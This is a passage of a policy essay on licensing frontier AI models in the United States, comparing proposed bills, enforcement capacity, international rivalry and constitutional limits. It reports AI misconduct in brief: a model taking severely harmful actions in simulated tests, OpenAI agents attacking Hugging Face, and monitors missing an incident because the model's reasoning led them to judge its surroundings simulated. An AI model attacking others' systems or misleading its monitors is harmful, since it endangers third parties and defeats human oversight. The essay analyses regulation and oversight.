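The incidents also count against the premise that tests predict harm, because Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. When Anthropic later simulated part of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models always correctly stated first that their surroundings were simulated, so the experiment cannot show how they would behave on the real internet. Anthropic says that building tests that represent how a model behaves in deployment is an open research problem.

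### Chips, weights and copies

Approval is easier to enforce when there are few producers, as Carpenter argues in the 2024 draft. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they need huge numbers of specialised chips in large data centres. Several works in Hatz's review compare these chips to the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons. One proposes "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and restrict non-members' access to essential inputs. Critics object that such a club could widen the gap between countries with advanced technology and those without.

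The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in a 2023 essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, that licensing would become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, because a government trying to keep an ability scarce would have to police more and more people. They also warned that licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies, so a flaw in one widely used model could affect all its users at once. They preferred to strengthen the defences of whatever an attacker might target.

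Kapoor and Narayanan are right about any fixed level of ability. Lindsey cites a projection for California's S.B. 1047 in which the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 28 per cent a year. Suppose better methods also halve the computing needed for the same result each year. A model that cost $1 billion to train would then cost about $47 million to match after three years, and about $6 million after five.

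Training frontier models may stay expensive, because developers have tended to put their savings into training even larger models. A government that controls the supply of chips could therefore keep control of each year's most powerful models, but many others would be able to build similar ones within a few years.

Copying can end this period early. If a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief steals them, the cost of training no longer restricts who can use the model, and the failed controls on encryption become a better guide than the controls on reactor fuel. Distillation also lets a competitor reproduce some of a model's abilities for much less than the original developer paid. A large automated attack would still be hard for someone with a copy and few chips, because running thousands of agents at once takes a great deal of computing power. But a shortage of chips would not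 stop someone who needed dangerous advice only once.

### Whether officials can keep up

The FDA aims to review a new drug within ten months, and reviews of reactors and airliners can take years. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 publicly available in July 2026 and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. A ten-month review of GPT-5.6 would have lasted until the following spring, and the model would have been out of date by then.

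Staffing and access to information are also problems. Guha and colleagues stress that a rule must be feasible for the institution that runs it as well as technically possible. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators see hundreds or even thousands of figures from each bank every quarter. By contrast, few people who understand frontier models work for governments. AI developers are reluctant to share details of their models, and some do not fully document their own tests.

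METR's investigation shows how much work one incident can create. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 extremely long records to examine, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says this left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again affected some drafting and redaction decisions. An authority with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about that.

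Officials could use AI to read more material, but the model under review might mislead that AI. Anthropic tested a new set of monitors on its past incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model's written reasoning led the monitors to classify its environment as simulated, so they reported no real harm.

The task is smaller than it looks, however, because a licensing authority for frontier models would have few products to examine. It could also start early. *Certified Safe* proposes that officials and the developer agree on safety requirements and tests while the model is in training, so that less work remains at the end. Developers also spend time on safety even when no law requires it. OpenAI told Fortune that it had delayed Astra by weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and an official review during that time might have added little further delay.

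Aircraft certification is the closest precedent, because a small agency examines complicated products from a few large manufacturers. It also shows what can go wrong when the agency lets the manufacturer's employees do most of the checking. No government yet has an agency that could review every frontier model on schedule, but there are few enough models that a government could create such an agency.

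### Rivals at home and abroad

Competition discourages companies from being cautious on their own. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work over safety concerns in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that its precautions were sufficient for it to continue. A US licensing law would apply to both companies, so neither would lose customers to the other by waiting for approval. The law would not apply to a company that develops its models in China and does not sell them in the United States.

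The best American models are some months ahead of the best Chinese ones, so American companies have some time to wait for approval. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. A review of a few weeks would use up part of the lead in models, while a ten-month review could use up all of it.

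The lead may also be less secure than it looks. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work is included in Hatz's review, describes how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Ord expects that the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak even under security as strict as the bomb laboratory's, and that rivals would stay close behind. Another study in the review finds that races are especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched.

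The importance of foreign rivals depends on the type of harm. A foreign drug company needs American approval before it can sell to American patients. The same rule could protect American customers from an unsafe foreign chatbot, but it would not stop someone abroad from using an unlicensed model to attack American computers. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international rules would matter far more for AI than for medicines. They also point out that countries do not always compete by weakening their rules. European drug regulators once had lower standards than the FDA, then moved towards the American approach, and many observers now consider them stricter than the FDA.

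Nuclear history suggests which AI agreements are realistic. In 1946, the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. It would have required countries to surrender all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after each was vulnerable to the other. By the same reasoning, China is unlikely to accept rules that would make the American lead in AI permanent.

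After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. Neither country has promised to hold back a model at the other's request. China already requires companies to get approval before they offer a chatbot to the public, so it does not object to prior approval in principle, but its tests mostly concern what the chatbot says.

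### Starting with lighter rules

Carpenter and Ezell think the conditions for an effective approval system may not exist yet, but they do not expect this to last. American drug law began with light rules in 1906 and grew stricter in steps, each depending partly on advances in pharmacology and statistics. Lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reports, could similarly help officials learn how to define a dangerous model and which tests are informative.

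Carpenter adds in the draft that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, so a government could try part of an approval system and drop it if it failed. The American ban on supersonic flight over land has lasted more than fifty years, which gives some reason to doubt this.

Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the gradual approach works only if the early accidents are small enough to learn from.

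Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They want institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against the risks.

Licensing and resilience can complement each other. If an authority holds back a model that is good at hacking, banks and hospitals can use the delay to repair their software before attackers get anything similar. The delay would achieve much less without those repairs, because cheaper models with the same abilities would arrive anyway.

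## Design choices in a licence for frontier models

Congress had passed no law on frontier models by early December 2026, but members had proposed several bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three they take most seriously in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article for the news site Transformer. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

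The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would create a full licensing system, with approval required before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan were among the sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates to 23 July. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support.

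Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on another draft in September, with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. *Certified Safe*, the 2024 licensing proposal, is stricter than any of these because it would also require approval before training.

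| Proposal | When the check comes | Who tests | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Before training and again before deployment | Officials and the developer agree on the tests | The regulator, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Before internal or external deployment | Government evaluators | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Before release | Independent organisations | The regulator, by refusing approval |
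| FRONTIER Act, July text | At least every six months | Private evaluators with a federal licence | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| Anthropic's draft | Periodically | Private evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |

### Which models need approval

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later training, and places more duties on larger developers. Every developer of such a model must publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year. Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending needs a federally licensed evaluator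 to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

The FDA also has tiers, but it sorts medical devices by how dangerous they are, while FRONTIER sorts companies by how much money they have. That spares start-ups, but a company that had spent $9 billion could release a very dangerous model without a licensed evaluator judging its precautions. The company would have to explain in its safety framework how it used outside assessors to judge those precautions, and an auditor would check each year that it followed the framework, but neither the assessors nor the auditor would need a federal licence.

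The July text would let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. This is a mistake if dangerous abilities come to need less computing. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year. A model that needed 10²⁶ calculations in 2026 would need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2028, and the law would no longer cover a new model just as dangerous as the old one. The FDA can move a device into a higher class as well as a lower one, and an AI regulator could have the same power. It could also extend the law to any model that showed dangerous abilities in testing, whatever its size.

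Overseeing advanced chips and rented computing power would help officials find developers who don't apply for a licence. A bill in the 2023–24 U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee both, as well as frontier models.

### Training, internal use or release

Approval before release protects customers, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups cited such incidents in a letter asking the Senate to require more examination of models before companies use them internally or release them. The draft SAFE AI Act would require this.

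A developer makes many versions of a model and its staff try them constantly, so research would slow badly if each version had to wait a week for official approval. The NIH dealt with a similar problem in 1976 by setting containment levels for types of experiment. An AI regulator could likewise approve a developer's test facilities and monitoring once, then let any version run inside them. The developer would need a new decision only to connect a model to the internet or use it on the developer's own systems.

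*Certified Safe* puts the first of its two approvals before large-scale training. At that stage there is no model to test, so officials could judge only the developer's plans, its security and its record. The AEC gave construction permits to reactors on a similar basis, and the Detroit permit shows how hard it is to refuse a project that powerful people want built. But an early approval lets officials require protection against theft before the model exists.

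The draft SAFE AI Act would control more than individual models. Hashim and colleagues report that it would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. They think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The older licensing systems had no equivalent, because drugs and aircraft could not design their successors.

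### What the developer has to show

American regulators have used several standards of proof. Reactor builders had to give "reasonable assurance" of safety, and drug companies need "substantial evidence" that a drug works. A weaker option is to require developers to follow safety plans they wrote themselves. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published plans of this kind, although OpenAI once advocated licensing.

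Under the July text of FRONTIER, evaluators must decide whether a developer's precautions are "adequate to ensure" that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test would allow a very dangerous model if it were useful enough. Suppose a model would bring $500 billion of benefits and had a 10 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model could pass. The developer and its customers would get most of the benefits, while the damage might fall on people who had never used it.

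The SAFE AI Act draft would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. FRONTIER, even as revised, has no binding federal safety standards, and Anthropic's draft would not let the Commerce Department set any. Standards written now might be poor, because little is known about testing for the worst risks, but that is a weak reason to have none. Without a standard, a lenient evaluator and a strict one could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. It would be better to let an agency revise the standards, as the FAA does when it adds special conditions for an unusual aircraft.

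### Who does the testing

Boeing's employees approved much of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf, and Volkswagen cheated on an emissions test whose conditions it knew in advance. Developers will always do most of the testing of their own models because they know them best, but someone else should be able to repeat the important tests and choose new ones.

Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay private evaluators, as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results" (Politico, cited in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. The lawyer Charlie Bullock predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price (quoted in Hashim, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety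 first' approach*, 2026). The ban on contingent payments would not solve this problem, because a developer could still switch to a more lenient evaluator the next year.

FRONTIER's July text would license evaluators, check where their money comes from, and revoke the licence of any that approved inadequate precautions. But the developer would still choose its evaluator. A licensed evaluator would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing its licence would be the main penalty it faced.

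In an August framework, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the government test models itself and later accredit private verifiers, assigning one to each type of risk. Developers could still hire accredited verifiers, but could not choose who carried out the assigned audits. The group's paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government has to do the testing first because there is no market of private testers yet.

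There are also few developers to test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, counts roughly five frontier laboratories, and suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. OpenAI itself points out in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that the government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can replicate. A bill drafted in June, the forerunner of FRONTIER, would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office. If only half of that went to testing, it would still come to about $10 million a year for each of the five laboratories.

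Under the draft SAFE AI Act, evaluators would work inside the companies, much as the NRC's resident inspectors work at nuclear plants. Inspectors who see a plant every day notice more than those who only visit. But they may grow friendly with the people they inspect, so agencies usually move them after a few years.

### Deadlines and silence

A licensing law for AI has to specify whether a developer may deploy a model if the regulator hasn't decided by the deadline, and that choice matters more than the deadline's length. The 1938 US drug law allowed sales in that situation, but since 1962 new drugs have needed explicit approval.

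The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a blueprint in which the government must evaluate each frontier model but cannot block it, and the developer may release the model when the deadline passes. The institute notes that this requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases. A bill blocked in the Senate in September would have given the government 45 days of access before release. Access for a fixed period helps officials prepare for a model, but they cannot stop its release unless they also have the power to refuse approval.

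If the law treats an unanswered application as refused, an understaffed agency can keep a good model off the market for months without giving a reason. Requiring a written decision by the deadline, and letting the developer ask a court to order one, would reduce the damage. Officials could also allow a limited release, for example to hospitals or security teams, while they finished their review.

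Developers could safely be allowed to deploy a model much like ones already approved if the agency doesn't object by a deadline, as is already the rule for drug trials. That rule would be reckless for models with new and dangerous abilities, because those are the ones the agency is most likely to run out of time to review.

Laws also take time to come into force. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, but most of it would take effect only 18 months after it passed. The power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once.

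### Changes and incidents after approval

A developer can add tools to an approved model, train it further or let customers adapt it. Developers might put off fixing security flaws if every change needed approval, but if no changes did, a developer could get a harmless version approved and add dangerous capabilities later.

FRONTIER's July text defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change to a model's deployment that makes a new risk assessment necessary. Its examples include adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune the model and publishing its weights. The developer would have to publish a new report but would not need permission. Officials would have 180 days to write more exact criteria.

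Boeing's changes to MCAS suggest that the developer should not be the only one to decide which changes matter. Since 2022, American law has let a company that makes software for medical devices submit a plan for future changes with its original application. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without returning for approval. An AI developer could get advance permission for routine updates in the same way, and return for approval if a test showed that a dangerous ability had grown.

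After release, the July text would require a developer to report a serious incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone might die. The 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it could have reported nothing that week and still met the deadline. A reporting rule therefore also needs to require developers to monitor for incidents.

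The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would make incidents easier to investigate. Lieu's office says it would require the largest developers to preserve the records that investigators need, much as airliners carry flight recorders. They would also have to report incidents and be able to shut their systems down.

### One model under three bills

Suppose a very large developer finishes training a model called Quill, starts using it internally on day 1 and plans to release it on day 30. An independent evaluator starts testing on day 1 and concludes on day 40 that Quill could attack power stations without human help, and that its safeguards would not prevent this. The MONITOR Act, the July text of FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft all rely on outside evaluators, so assume the same evaluator makes the same discovery under each.

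| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Internal use begins | Internal use begins | Internal use begins |
| Day 30 | No release without approval | The developer releases Quill and a report on it | The developer releases Quill |
| Day 40 | The evaluator finds the danger, and the regulator can refuse approval | The evaluator finds the danger | The evaluator finds the danger |
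| Day 43 | Quill is still unreleased | Deadline for the evaluator to tell the Commerce Secretary | Deadline for the evaluator to tell the Commerce Department |
| Day 44 | Quill is still unreleased | The Secretary can suspend Quill | The department can start preparing a court case |
| Who decides | The regulator | The Secretary, then a court | A court |
| On what ground | The developer has no approval | An imminent catastrophic risk | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

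Under MONITOR, the public never gets the dangerous version. But if the evaluator is wrong, the public loses a good model. Even if the evaluator finds nothing, customers wait at least ten days longer than the developer planned.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Quill is available for two weeks before anyone can stop it based on the evaluator's findings. The Secretary normally has to warn the developer and let it fix the problem before issuing an order, but can skip this if the danger is too urgent. A provisional order issued on day 44 takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer then has until day 54 to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until day 84 to decide, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.

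The provisional order expires on day 89 at the latest. To keep Quill suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making new findings. If day 89 passes without a final order, the developer can put Quill back on sale, and the Secretary cannot issue another provisional order unless the facts have materially changed. The developer therefore benefits if the Secretary fails to act, as it did under the 1938 drug law.

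The developer can generally go to court only after the final order. If the Secretary issues that order on day 85, Quill will have been suspended for 41 days before a judge can consider whether the suspension was justified. Anyone who breaks an order can be fined up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violators can go to prison for up to ten years.

Anthropic's draft reverses the order of events, so Quill stays on sale until a judge blocks it. To have it blocked, the Commerce Department has to prepare its own case, separate from the evaluator's, and petition a federal court. The judge decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and has to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode, quoted by Hashim, objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of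 leaving the model available.

This protects the developer of a safe model very well, but it protects everyone else only if judges can master the technical evidence quickly. After the draft leaked, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the section overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that later proposals would address some other criticisms.

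None of the three bills would make the developer wait before using Quill internally. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, government evaluators would test Quill before day 1 and might find the danger then. If the developer had published Quill's weights on day 30, an order from the Secretary or a judge would not retrieve the copies. FRONTIER's orders also cover later models trained largely on a suspended model's outputs, but in practice they could not be enforced against strangers who had already downloaded the suspended model.

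### The limits of American law

A president cannot create a general licence for AI by order. Congress has to pass a statute, and since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. It is doubtful that export law, which the government used against Anthropic's Fable, covers remote use of a model. A licensing statute would clarify the government's power and give developers ways to challenge it.

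Some of those protections already exist in general law. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency usually has to publish a draft rule and consider comments on it. A court can overturn a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and can order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably. Before an agency withdraws a licence, it normally has to give the holder a written warning and a chance to comply, except in cases of wilful misconduct or danger to the public.

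The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, is a less predictable limit. If publishing a model counts as speech, requiring a licence to do so is a prior restraint, a ban on speaking without the government's permission. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must grant the licence or go to court within a short, fixed time, that the censor must carry the burden of proof, and that the court must decide promptly.

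Courts applied this rule to software in the encryption cases of the 1990s. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code. It held that source code could be speech, and that the export licensing system failed the *Freedman* test because officials had too much discretion and no firm deadlines, and applicants could not go to court. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. Another appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

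Model weights may differ from source code, because programmers can read source code to learn how a program works, but weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. A model's answers look more like speech, but in 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The Supreme Court has not settled whether weights or outputs are protected.

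The government's best argument is that it would license what a model can do, such as break into a power station, rather than the content of its output. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit system does not need all the *Freedman* safeguards, though it does need clear standards and a way to appeal. An American court would strike down China's test for "core socialist values". A test for help with biological weapons is a harder case, because instructions are also a form of speech. FRONTIER's July text reduces the problem by excluding information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form.

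Anthropic's draft comes closest to meeting the *Freedman* standard, since the government would have to go to court before it could block anything. FRONTIER's provisional orders are the most open to challenge because they can last 45 days before a judge reviews them, although the bill lets a developer argue in court at any time that the law itself is unconstitutional.

### Open weights

Many supporters of open models fear that licensing would put an end to such models. Anyone can inspect an open model, adapt it and run it without sending private data to a large company. But a developer that has published a model's weights could not guarantee the control that a licence usually requires.

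A high threshold would remove most of this objection, because nearly all open models would stay below it. For a model above it, the regulator could first approve access through the developer's own computers, then decide whether to allow release of the weights after some months of evidence from real use. It should require stronger proof at the second stage, because releasing the weights cannot be undone.

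Some loss would remain, because a serious licensing system would probably delay the release of the most capable models' weights and might keep some of them closed for good. The best open models are Chinese, so American users could turn to those instead. An American licence would therefore protect more against an open model ahead of all others than against one whose equal was already available abroad.

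### Established companies

Evidence from drugs and medical devices supports the worry that licensing favours companies that already have money and lawyers. For frontier models the effect may be smaller, because the cost of training already keeps small companies out. If approval cost $20 million and training cost $1 billion, approval would add 2 per cent to the training cost. Waiting for approval could hurt a young company more than the fee would, since the company may have only one product.

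Congress could waive fees for smaller developers, as it does for a small company's first drug, and publish the standards and past decisions so that newcomers don't have to pay experts to guess what officials want. It could also keep the largest developers from writing the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation signed the letter calling for standards set by "the government, not AI companies". Newcomers have less to fear from strict public rules than from a secret framework that only their largest competitors have seen.

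### Political abuse

An official who can block a model can also threaten to block it. Fear of such threats is realistic after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the withdrawal of Fable, and it explains much of Anthropic's draft. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thinks Anthropic is more afraid that the government will enforce rules against it than that the government will be unable to enforce them against everyone.

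FRONTIER's July text includes several protections, requiring the Secretary to give written reasons for an order, state what the developer must do to get it lifted, publish every final order and tell Congress about each order within three days. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* also stresses that no federal official, including the president, could use any other means to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This rule would prevent a repeat of the Fable order if officials gave the same kind of reason, but not if they gave a different one, such as doubts about a military supplier's loyalty.

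The Secretary is also a political appointee whom the president can dismiss, and the July text would let the Secretary act against the advice of the bill's AI security official. A separate commission would be more independent of the president, but it could also overrule its experts, as the AEC did when it approved the Detroit reactor.

Congress could combine FRONTIER's speed with the court review in Anthropic's draft. An emergency order could take effect at once but expire after 14 days unless a judge confirmed it. Federal courts already use that limit for restraining orders issued without warning the other side. The judge would weigh the harm of leaving the model available as well as the harm of blocking it. A president who wanted to punish a company could block its model for two weeks, but would need evidence to block it for longer.
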